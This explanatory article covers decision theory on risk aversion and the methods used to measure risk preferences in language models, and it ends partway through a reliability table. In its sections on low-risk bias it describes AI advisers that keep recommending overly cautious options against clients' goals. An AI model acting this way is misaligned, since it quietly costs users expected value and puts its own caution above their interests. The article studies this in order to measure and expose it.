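# Risk aversion in language models: how they choose between safe and risky options in strategic decisions, and how this is measured

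## Risk, risk aversion and what would count as a bias

Risk aversion is a willingness to accept a lower average payoff for a more certain outcome. A person who takes a sure 8 dollars over an even chance of 20 dollars or nothing is risk-averse, because the bet pays 10 dollars on average. Economists have argued about such choices since the eighteenth century. Researchers now test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on the same kind of choice, because people and companies ask these models for advice on investments and product launches and sometimes let them decide. A model that always leaned towards the safe option could cost its users a lot of money without anyone noticing, because a single cautious recommendation rarely looks like a mistake.

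A language model writes by repeatedly computing, from the text so far, a probability for each possible next piece of text and picking one. It first learns to do this by training on a very large body of writing. A second stage, post-training, teaches it to be helpful, honest and harmless and, in recent models, to reason through problems. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and a model may work out the 10-dollar average there before it names a choice. A model has no rent to pay or savings to lose, so any good reason for caution has to come from the situation of whoever it is working for.

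### A sure 8 or an even chance of 20

The expected value of a bet is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For a bet with equal chances of paying 20 dollars or nothing, it is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 dollars. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a particular chooser finds exactly as good as the bet. If someone would swap this bet for 7 dollars but no less, her certainty equivalent is 7 dollars. Her risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, or 3 dollars, which is what she would give up, on average, to be rid of the risk. Pratt also calls it the insurance premium in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (2013, reprinted from 1964).

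A risk-neutral chooser's certainty equivalent equals the bet's expected value of 10, so she takes the bet over a sure 8. A risk-seeking chooser's is above 10, and she might turn down even a sure 12. Someone who takes the 8 has a certainty equivalent of 8 or lower, so her risk premium is at least 2, but this choice doesn't show whether it is 2 or 9.

The classic explanation of why people pay such a premium comes from the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), the English version of a Latin paper from 1738, describes a very poor man with a lottery ticket that is equally likely to be worth 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought the poor man should sell it for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. If he was right about both, the ticket cannot be worth its expected value, 10,000 ducats,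 to everyone. He proposed replacing each sum of money with its utility, the good it does the person who receives it, and averaging the utilities. That average is the bet's expected utility.

Suppose utility is the square root of the amount of money. Then 20 dollars has a utility of about 4.47 and 0 dollars has a utility of 0, so the bet has an expected utility of about 2.24. A sure 5 dollars has the same utility, so the risk premium is 5 dollars, the difference between the bet's expected value of 10 dollars and that sure 5. The sure 8 dollars is clearly the better choice. The bet is worth less than its expected value because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The first 8 dollars add 2.83 units of utility, while the next 12 add only 1.64.

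Bernoulli's paper quotes a 1728 letter in which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer had already applied square-root utility to a puzzle. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is 1 ducat if heads comes on the first throw, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, doubling each time. Every possible throw adds half a ducat to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, yet no sensible person would pay 20 ducats to play. With square-root utility, Cramer valued the game at just under 3 ducats. Bernoulli preferred a logarithmic curve, on which the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what one already owns.

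The choice depends heavily on what the chooser already owns. The calculation that gave 5 dollars assumed she owned nothing else. If we apply the same square root to her total wealth, a person with 4.50 dollars finds the bet and the sure 8 dollars equally good. With 1,000 dollars, her certainty equivalent is about 9.98 dollars, so she is practically risk-neutral. Bernoulli also observed that when the stakes are tiny compared with a person's fortune, the relevant part of the curve is almost straight, so the old rule of expected value stays approximately valid in "games of insignificant moment."

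### How people depart from the standard

Expected utility is mostly a theory of how people ought to choose. The best-known account of how they do choose is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present situation, and pay little attention to their total wealth. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size. If a loss weighs twice as much, an even chance of winning 11 dollars or losing 10 has a value of 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 20 = −4.5, and the person refuses it. People also tend to seek risk when choosing between losses. Many who take the sure gain of 8 dollars would refuse a sure loss of 8 in favor of an even chance of losing 20 or nothing, although that gamble loses 10 on average.

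People also give small probabilities more weight than they deserve, which helps explain why one person buys both lottery tickets and insurance. Long before prospect theory, the economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, credited Adam Smith with observing that people readily bet a little on a slim chance of winning a lot, even at bad odds, and commonly refuse a small chance of a large loss even when the odds favour them. Prospect theory describes these habits but doesn't recommend them. A language model trained on human writing might well reproduce them, which would explain its caution without justifying it.

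Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases like those discussed so far, in which the chooser knows the odds. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can work out the odds, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any class of similar ones. He thought most business decisions involve uncertainty. Later writers often call it "ambiguity", especially when the chooser has some information about the odds but not enough. Knight also held that the distinction does not affect how a person acts in a single isolated decision, because she turns her hunch into a rough probability and treats it like any other.

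Later work cast doubt on that last claim. Daniel Ellsberg, then a strategic analyst at the RAND Corporation, imagined one urn with exactly 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most of the people he asked preferred the known urn whether they were betting on red or on black. No single estimate of the unknown mix can justify both choices, because if red has less than a one-half chance there, black must have more. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, suggested that many people facing such vagueness act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their own best estimates. In the opening choice, suppose the chance of winning 20 is vague and the chooser's best guess is one half. If she acts as if it were 35 per cent, she values the bet at 7 and takes the sure 8, even though her utility is linear.

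### When caution is an error

Bernoulli gave an early example of too much caution. A Petersburg merchant has goods worth 10,000 rubles in Amsterdam. Five ships in a hundred are lost on the way, so the expected loss is 500 rubles, and the insurer charges 800. By the logarithmic rule, the merchant should insure if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles and ship the goods uninsured if it is above. If the price falls to 600, the threshold rises to 20,478 rubles. Bernoulli wrote that a richer merchant who insured even at that price would have "acted much too cautiously." Nobody can therefore judge a cautious choice without knowing whose money is at stake and how much of it they have.

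Expected utility theory leaves very little room for risk aversion when the stakes are small. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that, under this theory, even mild aversion to small bets implies an absurd aversion to large ones. Someone who refuses an even chance of winning 11 dollars or losing 10 must gain no more utility from the next 11 dollars than she got from the last 10. A dollar at the top of that 21-dollar range is therefore worth at most ten elevenths as much to her as a dollar at the bottom. If she would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, the same drop recurs every 21 dollars, and the drops compound.

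As her wealth rises, the value of each extra dollar falls so fast that all the money in the world is worth at most 231 times (21 × 11) what a dollar is worth to her now. As her wealth falls, each dollar becomes worth at least a tenth more for every 21 dollars she loses, so losing 168 dollars takes away more than 240 times what a dollar is worth to her now. She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing 168 dollars or winning any sum, even a billion. Almost nobody is like that, so the curve of people's utility for wealth can hardly explain why they turn down small favourable bets. Rabin himself suspected that loss aversion was the reason.

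Some economists have objected that the proof applies only to versions of expected utility in which utility attaches to total wealth. If it attaches to income from the bet instead, the absurd conclusion no longer follows. Rabin's defenders answer that utility of income is prospect theory's reference point under another name. On either view, utility of total wealth does not justify refusing small bets. When a language model is tested with 10-dollar bets, a curve fitted to its choices can likewise give absurd predictions for a decision about 10 million dollars.

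There is another defence of caution, and it does not depend on wealth. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014) that expected utility leaves out a legitimate part of rational choice. Besides how much a person values each outcome and how likely she thinks it is, there is how much she cares about what happens in the worse cases as against the better ones. Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and works up, in what Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, calls a "worst-case-up recipe." For a bet with two outcomes the value is

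u(worst) + r(p) × (u(best) − u(worst)),

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) is just p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², which is the running example of Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, an even chance counts for only a quarter. Let utility be equal to money, and the bet on 20 or nothing is worth 0 + 0.25 × 20 = 5.

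The square root gave the same figure, because the two rules agree on every bet that pays either some prize or nothing, whatever the odds. They differ once the worst outcome is above zero. If both prizes rise by 10 dollars, to an even chance of 10 or 30, the square-root chooser values the bet at about 18.7, while Buchak's chooser values it at 15. The risk premium falls from 5 to 1.3 for the square-root chooser and stays at 5 for Buchak's. A person of Buchak's kind can therefore stay cautious about small bets however rich she becomes, without Rabin's absurdity. With r(p) = p², she refuses an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10, but she will risk 100 dollars once the possible win exceeds 300. Her rule may avoid Rabin's problem less fully than this one calculation suggests, because *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that arguments similar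 to Rabin's also apply to general alternatives to expected utility.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks it is irrational to choose in Buchak's way, and one of his arguments concerns accuracy. Suppose a person is offered a bet on heads that pays 100, a bet on tails that pays 100, and a sure 50. An expected-utility chooser values all three at 50, while a chooser with r(p) = p² values the two bets at 25 each. However the coin lands, the squared differences between the valuations and the actual payoffs add up to 5,000 for the expected-utility chooser and 6,250 for the other, so the expected-utility valuations are more accurate. Buchak replies that this is a flaw in a set of estimates, and that it does not lead the cautious person to pick an option that is worse in every case.

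Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, also argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. He does this by describing outcomes more finely, so that getting 20 dollars in one gamble counts as a different outcome from getting 20 dollars in another. Buchak grants that his construction is consistent but thinks it confuses two attitudes by combining them in one number. Changing the zero point of the original utility scale, which should make no difference, can change which of these finer outcomes ranks higher.

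Philosophers have not settled whether a person may reasonably give extra weight to the worst case, as Buchak argues, but the answer matters less for a language model than one might expect. Even if Buchak is right, that attitude concerns the person's own prospects, and it does not entitle an adviser to apply its own attitude to risk. Daniel Bernoulli's cousin Nicolas drew a similar distinction in 1732. He accepted Daniel's new rule for valuing gambles when a man evaluates his own prospects, but thought the case was different when a third person evaluates them as a judge.

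### Why a firm should be close to neutral

The case for risk-neutrality is strongest when the client is a large company, and it starts with the benefits of spreading risk. In Bernoulli's example, a trader has 4,000 ducats' worth of goods at home and 8,000 abroad, and one ship in ten is lost at sea. The goods abroad are worth 6,751 ducats to him if they travel on one ship and 7,033 if they are split between two. With more ships, the figure approaches their expected value of 7,200. Knight described two methods with a similar effect. One is to pool many uncertain ventures, so that good and bad luck partly cancel. The other is to divide a loss among many people, since a thousand dollars lost by each of a hundred people hurts less than a hundred thousand lost by one.

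Pooling bets also makes them more attractive to Buchak's cautious chooser. With r(p) = p², a single bet with a 50% chance of 20 and otherwise nothing is worth 5 to her. Two independent bets taken together are worth 12.5, or 6.25 each, and a hundred are worth about 9.4 each, well above the sure 8. So even someone who defends giving extra weight to the worst case has reason to take favourable bets when she considers many of them together.

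Shareholders can pool risks by investing in many companies and divide them by owning a small part of each. Suppose a hundred companies each choose between a safe project that yields 8 million dollars and a risky one with an even chance of 20 million or nothing, and an investor owns one ten-thousandth of each company. If every company chooses the safe project, she receives 80,000 dollars. If every company chooses the risky one, and the outcomes are independent, she receives 100,000 dollars on average, with less than a one-in-fifty chance of receiving under 80,000. Almost any investor would prefer the risky projects. A manager who rejects one because it might fail is protecting her from a risk she has already greatly reduced by owning shares in the other ninety-nine companies.

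The argument supports only "near neutral" because it has limits. It fails to the extent that the projects fail together, as they might in a recession. It is weak for a family firm whose owners have most of their money in it. It also does not cover a project that could bankrupt the company. Knight makes an exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune at stake, and a firm that goes bankrupt also loses every later project. Much of what looks like risk aversion in such cases is an expected-value calculation that counts all the costs, including bankruptcy, so a risk-neutral owner may decline the bet too.

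### What makes a decision strategic

A strategic decision, unlike a routine one, is large for the organisation that takes it and at least partly irreversible. Its costs and returns are spread over several periods, feedback comes late, and rivals' moves often change the result. Typical examples are entering a new market, building a factory and dropping an established product. Few important business choices have the known odds and payoffs of a coin toss for stated prizes.

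When an investment is irreversible, waiting can be worthwhile even for a firm that doesn't dislike risk. Consider a firm with $8 million, which it can keep or invest in a plant that will be worth $20 million or nothing with equal probability. Building now has an expected value of $10 million, compared with $8 million for keeping the money. If a year's delay would reveal which way demand is going, the firm could build only if the news is good and otherwise keep its $8 million. Waiting would then have an expected value of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 8 = $14 million, so a risk-neutral firm would wait. But if a rival would take the whole market during that year, waiting would leave the firm with only its $8 million, so it should build at once. With the same figures, a recommendation to wait can therefore be good or bad depending on what the competitor does.

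The other features make mistakes harder to see. A firm that enters a market and fails knows what it lost, but one that stays out seldom learns what it would have earned. Because feedback is so late and one-sided, an adviser who is always somewhat too cautious may keep a good reputation for years. The odds are also usually ambiguous, so a decision-maker may give extra weight to the worst case, as Ellsberg described, in addition to any aversion to known risks.

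### What counts as a low-risk bias

A low-risk bias is a repeated preference for the safer option when the goals of the person or firm being served do not justify the expected value given up. The preference must be repeated because one choice is weak evidence, especially from a model that may answer the same question differently the next time. Goals matter because, as Bernoulli's merchants show, no single amount of expected value is right for everyone to give up for safety. A model that recommends the sure 8 to a client who says she cannot sleep when her savings fluctuate is serving her, but the same recommendation costs a company an average of 2 if it has diversified owners and asked for the highest expected profit.

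Several other things, most obviously prudence, produce the same answer. A firm that must repay a debt of 8 tomorrow or close should take the sure 8. Thresholds can also favor the gamble, and a firm that owes 20 has good reason to take it. In Bernoulli's example, a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom will value that sum more than a poorer man would. A test that leaves out the client's debts and reserves cannot distinguish prudence from bias, because a sensible model may make its own assumptions about them.

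A model that declines to give financial advice has not chosen the sure 8, even if the client does nothing as a result. Researchers who count refusals as safe choices will exaggerate a model's risk aversion, but if they discard refusals, they may miss a real form of caution. It is best to report refusals separately.

Miscalculation is easier to detect. A model that miscalculates the bet's expected value as 6 and takes the safe 8 may still be risk-neutral. Asking for the expected value as well as the choice will usually show whether the model miscalculated or is averse to risk. Random errors should also favour the risky option about as often as the safe one. If they nearly always favour the safe one, the client loses just as much as with true risk aversion, but correcting the arithmetic may be enough to fix the problem.

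Short-sightedness is the hardest explanation to separate from risk aversion in strategic decisions, because the safe option usually pays sooner. Suppose a firm can take 8 today or a 50 per cent chance of 20 in five years. If it discounts future money at 5 per cent a year, the bet is worth about 7.8 today, so the firm should take the 8 even if it is neutral to risk. At 3 per cent the bet is worth about 8.6, and a risk-neutral firm should take it. If a model is told to use the 3 per cent rate and still chooses the 8, it may be avoiding either the risk or the wait. Offering the same two options with both payments on the same day would show which.

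## How risk preference is measured from choices between bets

A single choice, such as taking a sure 8 dollars over an even chance of 20, gives only a bound on a person's risk aversion. Economists narrow the estimate by offering many choices that differ in one respect, such as the odds or the size of the sure amount, and finding where the person switches from one option to the other. Researchers use these tests on language models with few changes. Each test misses some things, and some of these gaps matter more for a model than for a person.

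### The Holt and Laury list

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave 212 people a ten-row list of choices between two lotteries. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options. It is one in ten in the first row and rises by a tenth with each row until it is certain in the last. The participants chose A or B in every row, and the experimenters then picked one row at random and played the chosen option for real money.

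| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | r of someone who first picks B here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | below −0.95 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | below −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | −0.95 to −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.49 to −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.15 to 0.41 |
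| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 0.97 to 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | above 1.37 |

A risk-neutral person picks A four times and switches to B in row 5, where B's expected value first exceeds A's. Someone who waits until row 7 to switch has given up 18 cents of expected value in row 5 and 51 cents in row 6 to avoid the chance of getting only 10 cents. In row 10 everyone should pick B, because it pays $3.85 for certain and A pays $2.00 for certain.

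The last column of the table comes from a utility function with constant relative risk aversion, often shortened to CRRA:

u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r)

Here x is the payoff and r is the coefficient of risk aversion. With r = 0, utility is a straight line and the chooser is risk-neutral. A positive r means risk aversion, and a negative r means risk seeking. At r = 0.5, the function is the square root from the earlier examples, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect choices. At r = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the logarithm, which is Bernoulli's curve. "Constant relative" means that multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change any choice. A and B are equally good when r is about 0.15 in row 5 and about 0.41 in row 6, so a person who picks A in row 5 and B in row 6 must have an r between those two numbers.

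About two thirds of Holt and Laury's participants picked A more than four times. People became much more cautious when the experimenters multiplied all the prizes by 20 and paid them in cash, but their behaviour hardly changed when the larger prizes were hypothetical. A model cannot spend its winnings, so anyone comparing its answers about large sums with human data should check whether the humans stood to receive the money.

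The list has other weaknesses. In the first round, 28 of the 212 people went back from B to A at least once, which no single value of r can explain. Holt and Laury counted everyone's A choices, so they assigned these people an r as well. A mistake near the switching point also costs little, less than 20 cents on average in row 4 or 5.

A deeper problem is that the odds change from row to row, so an unusual attitude to probabilities can be mistaken for curved utility. Buchak's cautious chooser from the previous section, for example, counts a chance p of the better outcome as only p². If her utility equals the money she receives, she values A at 1.60 + 0.40p² and B at 0.10 + 3.75p², and first prefers B in row 7. Switching there implies an r of around a half, although her utility curve is a straight line.

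### How much to invest

In another common test, the chooser receives a sum of money and decides how much to invest in a risky asset. *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2013) describes a version in which the asset pays back either two and a half times the investment or nothing, with equal chances. Someone who starts with $10 and invests k dollars ends up with either 10 + 1.5k or 10 − k, so each dollar invested adds 25 cents on average. A risk-neutral chooser therefore invests all $10. Under the CRRA formula, the best investment is $3.33 for someone with r = 0.5 and $1.67 for someone with r = 1, so a single choice gives a fairly precise estimate of r.

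Risk-seeking and risk-neutral people both invest everything, so the test cannot distinguish them. Roughly a fifth of Crosetto and Filippin's participants were one or the other. Loss aversion is a second problem, because the starting money is an obvious reference point. If losses weigh twice as much as gains for someone, an equal chance of gaining 1.5k or losing k looks bad for any k, so she invests nothing. The formula would then classify her as extremely risk-averse, though she may only dislike ending up with less than she was given.

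The version in *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) has a more basic flaw, which is that the risky asset has no expected gain. They told each of 30 language models that it had $10 and could invest any part of it in an asset that "either doubles the investment or loses it all with a 50% chance", and they repeated the question 100 times. The average investment ran from $0.71 for Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, to the full $10, which one small open model invested every time. Whatever the model invests, it ends up with $10 on average, so a risk-neutral chooser has no reason to prefer one amount to another. Anyone with even slight risk aversion should invest nothing, so an r of 0.1 produces the same answer as an r of 2.

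An average investment of 3 dollars in this test cannot be converted into a value of r. The ranking of the models may still be informative, since Ouyang and colleagues found that it stayed broadly similar when they raised the endowment to 100 or 500 dollars. But a model that keeps all its money in this test gives up no expected value, so keeping it is not evidence of a bias toward low risk. The researchers also replaced each refusal with the average of that model's other answers, so the averages don't show how often each model refused to choose.

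### The certainty-equivalent ladder

In the ladder method, researchers hold the bet fixed and raise the sure amount step by step. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) used a bet with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. Tokens are an invented currency, chosen because models have read a great deal about how people treat money. The prompt offers the model a choice between 5 tokens for certain and the bet, and the model answers A or B. The researchers asked this question 50 times, then did the same for each whole number of tokens from 6 to 15, for 550 answers in all.

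At each of the eleven steps they recorded the share of answers that took the sure amount. This share should climb from near zero to near one as the sure amount grows. They fitted an S-shaped curve to it,

Pr(sure) = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bx)),

where x is the sure amount and a and b are the two numbers that make the curve fit best. The certainty equivalent is the x at which the curve crosses one half, which is −a/b. The steepness of the curve also carries information, because one model may switch abruptly between 7 and 8 tokens while another with the same certainty equivalent wavers all the way from 5 to 10.

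GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, had an average certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens. To convert this into r, set the utility of the sure amount equal to the expected utility of the bet. The factor 1/(1−r) cancels and the outcome of nothing adds nothing, which leaves

7.57^(1−r) = 0.5 × 20^(1−r).

Dividing by 20^(1−r) gives 0.3785^(1−r) = 0.5, so 1−r = ln 0.5 / ln 0.3785 ≈ 0.71 and r ≈ 0.29. On the Holt and Laury list, a person with this r would pick A in the first five rows and B from row 6 on.

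Mikaelson and colleagues treat a score of 9.49, rather than 10, as perfect risk neutrality because the sure amounts are whole numbers. A risk-neutral model takes the bet over 9 sure tokens and takes 11 sure tokens over the bet. At 10, the options are equally good and it has to break a tie. If it always chooses the sure 10, its share of sure choices jumps from zero at 9 to one at 10, and the fitted curve crosses one half midway between them, at about 9.5. If it always chose the bet, it would score about 10.5.

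Such data cannot show where between 9 and 10 the true switching point lies. A model with a certainty equivalent of 9.1, and so an r of about 0.12, would give the same answers as a risk-neutral model that chooses the sure amount when indifferent. Smaller steps reduce this problem. When the same researchers tested bets in dollars, they used 41 sure amounts spaced at 2.5 per cent of the bet's expected value. That prompt also states the expected value, which spares the model the arithmetic but may well encourage it to use expected value as its rule.

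The ladder also measures only a limited range of r. Its lowest sure amount, 5 tokens, is the certainty equivalent of someone with r = 0.5. Anyone more cautious takes the sure amount at every step, so the test shows only that their r is above 0.5. Quite a few people would fall in this group. In Holt and Laury's low-stakes rounds, 17 per cent of participants had an r above 0.68.

Applying an r estimated from one bet to other bets assumes that the formula is right. With r = 0.29, an even chance of 10 or 30 should have a certainty equivalent of about 19.2. A chooser of Buchak's kind whose certainty equivalent for the first bet was also 7.57 would value this one at only 17.6, so it takes a second ladder to tell the two apart. Mikaelson and colleagues decline to compute r because earlier research on language models does not support one stable utility function. They instead report where the certainty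 equivalent lies between the bet's lowest and highest payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 1 with 0.5 as neutral. On that scale, 7.57 out of 20 is 0.38. The scale also adjusts for a bet's spread, which limits how large the risk premium can be. The premium cannot exceed 15 per cent of expected value for a bet on 8.50 or 11.50, but it can reach almost 100 per cent for a bet on 20 or nothing.

Some models can be tested without repeating each question 50 times. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offer models menus of investments, such as one with an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 per cent, and another with an expected return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The model must answer immediately with a single letter. For open models, they read the internal scores from which the model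 computes the probability of each letter. At the standard setting, the difference between two letters' scores is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other, so a model that would pick A four times in five has a gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. The gap measures the strength of the preference as well as its direction. Because the model can't reason before answering, its choice may differ from what it would recommend after working through the numbers.

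### Asking a model to describe itself

The simplest method is to ask the model directly. Ouyang and colleagues asked each of their models 180 times whether, as an investor, it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. They shuffled the order of the options and counted refusals as a separate category. DOSPERT is a longer questionnaire, with 30 items about ethical, financial, health, recreational and social risks. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) has a model rate from 1 to 7 how likely it would be to do things such as "taking some questionable deductions on your income tax return", and separately how risky each one seems.

 

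The second rating matters because a model that avoids an activity may only be overestimating the danger. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) also separates a model's belief about the danger from how it acts on a given belief, using tasks such as steering a drone.

It is doubtful whether models' self-descriptions predict their choices. Ouyang and colleagues found that models which called themselves risk-loving invested more. But *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against such a link from an experiment on four small open models. The experiment used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it works. Patterns built from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31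 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in none of 40 combinations on two risk-taking games. Patterns built from the models' own choices in the games had large effects on behaviour and weak effects on self-description.

Larger models may describe their own behaviour more accurately, but *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), which covers risk-taking and three other behaviours in 11 leading models, also finds that self-descriptions match behaviour only in some cases. People's self-descriptions are a weak guide to their choices too. Crosetto and Filippin cite research in which a general question about willingness to take risks explained about 6 per cent of the variation in lottery choices. A questionnaire can show how a model talks about risk, but any claim about what it will choose needs a test in which it makes choices.

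### Own choice, advice and imitation

Studies often mix three questions: which option the model would take for itself, which option a particular user should take, and which option a person of a certain description would take. The same answer, "the sure 8", can be harmless for one question and a mistake for another.

When a model chooses between bets for itself, there is hardly a right answer, but its choices can reveal a default that might carry over into other work. When it advises a client, its advice should be judged by the client's goals and finances, and a bias toward low risk matters most here. When it predicts what a person will choose, the prediction is good if it matches what such people do, even if their choice is unwise, so correctly predicting that a nervous saver will take a sure payoff doesn't show that the model itself is cautious.

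A prompt can make it unclear what a model's choice measures. When Mikaelson and colleagues have a model decide on behalf of a user, they tell it to estimate what that user would prefer. A cautious answer might then reflect an assessment of what is good for the user or a prediction that most people are cautious.

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied only imitation. It used survey data from 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 in Dhaka and 145 in Nanjing, who had each made nine or ten lottery choices. The Nanjing survey used Holt and Laury's original payoffs. For each person, the researchers told GPT-4o and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, to play a survey respondent of the same age, gender, education, income and city. Each model then made the same choices as that person had faced, without explaining them. The researchers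 ran each choice three times, kept the majority answer, and used the CRRA formula to estimate r for the real people and their imitations.

| City | Real people's average r | GPT-4o's imitation | o1-mini's imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

GPT-4o's imitations were more risk-averse than the real participants in every city, and o1-mini's were in every city except Hong Kong. The gaps were large. For example, one Sydney bet offered an even chance of 20 or 0.50, worth 10.25 on average. Someone with the real participants' average r would swap it for a guaranteed 7.30 or so, while someone with the r of GPT-4o's imitations would accept about 1.70. Prompts in Chinese widened the gap, raising GPT-4o's r for Nanjing from 0.357 to 0.951.

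These models are now two years old, so the figures are out of date. The figures also show only that the models misjudged other people, not how the models would have chosen for themselves or advised a client. A model might overestimate how cautious people are and still give a company risk-neutral advice.

### What even-odds bets leave out

Most of the ladder's results come from bets with a 50 per cent chance of each outcome, which Mikaelson and colleagues list among the limits of their method. Such bets would not reveal whether a chooser gives small chances too much weight, as people tend to, and many serious decisions involve a small chance of ruin or of an enormous gain. With an r of 0.29, the formula predicts a certainty equivalent of about $1.60 for a ticket that pays $1,000 one time in a hundred and is worth $10 on average. A chooser who overweights small chances might pay more than $10.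 The formula's prediction can also be too high. For a bet that pays $10.10 with a 99 per cent chance and otherwise nothing, it predicts about $9.96, but someone who treats the 1 per cent chance of nothing as if it were 10 per cent would accept about $9.10.

Measuring attitudes toward losses requires separate tests. One method, used in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, is to find the prize x that makes someone indifferent between no bet and an even chance of winning x or losing $8. A person who needs x to be $16 may well weigh losses twice as heavily as gains. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that, when choosing between losses, GPT-4 avoided risk but GPT-4 Turbo, a version of the same model, sought it. Models can also mishandle negative numbers. According to *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), GPT-4o often misread the size of certainty equivalents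 for bets with a negative expected value, which can make a model appear to prefer risk.

Risk preference is hardest to measure when the odds are unknown. In the balloon task, one of the two games that Kocielnik and colleagues used, each pump of a balloon earns money until the balloon bursts and the player loses everything. In the standard version, the player doesn't know how likely the next pump is to burst the balloon. Crosetto and Filippin told their participants that the balloon would burst within 100 pumps, in which case a risk-neutral player should stop at 50. Without that information, a player who stops at 20 may dislike risk, dislike not knowing the odds, or believe that balloons burst early. A burst also ends the round before the player has shown when they would have stopped. A cleaner test would run the same ladder twice, first with a draw from Ellsberg's known urn and then with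 one from his unknown urn, letting the model pick the winning colour each time. If the model's certainty equivalent fell from 9.5 to 7 tokens, the difference of 2.5 tokens would measure its aversion to not knowing the odds.

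## Whether a measured preference is real or an effect of the question

Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first in the prompt. If the sure amount comes first, it takes 5 tokens over an even chance of 20 or nothing, which looks extremely cautious. If the bet comes first, it turns down a sure 15 tokens for the same bet, which looks reckless. The model has no attitude to risk, but a researcher who used only one order could ask a thousand times, get the same answer every time and conclude that its preference was very firm.

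Researchers therefore need to ask the same question again and also ask it in forms that should make no difference, such as with the options reversed. Psychologists call these checks test-retest and parallel-forms reliability. A stable model makes the same choice in both.

### Rewording a 20-token bet

Mikaelson and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran both checks on the 20-token ladder described earlier, with its eleven sure amounts and 50 repetitions of each question. They tested four leading models of 2026: Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic), Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) and Grok 4.6 (xAI).

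The researchers reversed the order of the options and asked for the answer as multiple choice, free text or JSON, a data format for computer programs. They showed the eleven sure amounts either together in one prompt or each in a separate one. They also wrote 37 structural variants, which mostly keep the information the same but change its form. One replaces "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times", and others put the options in a table or imitate a legal document, a detective novel or a children's game. There are also 31 semantic variants, one of which is the unchanged prompt. The other 30 add a sentence that should not change a settled preference, such as "It is a Tuesday" or a remark that a financial adviser will review the answer.

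| What changes between questions | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Structural variants | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Semantic variants | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

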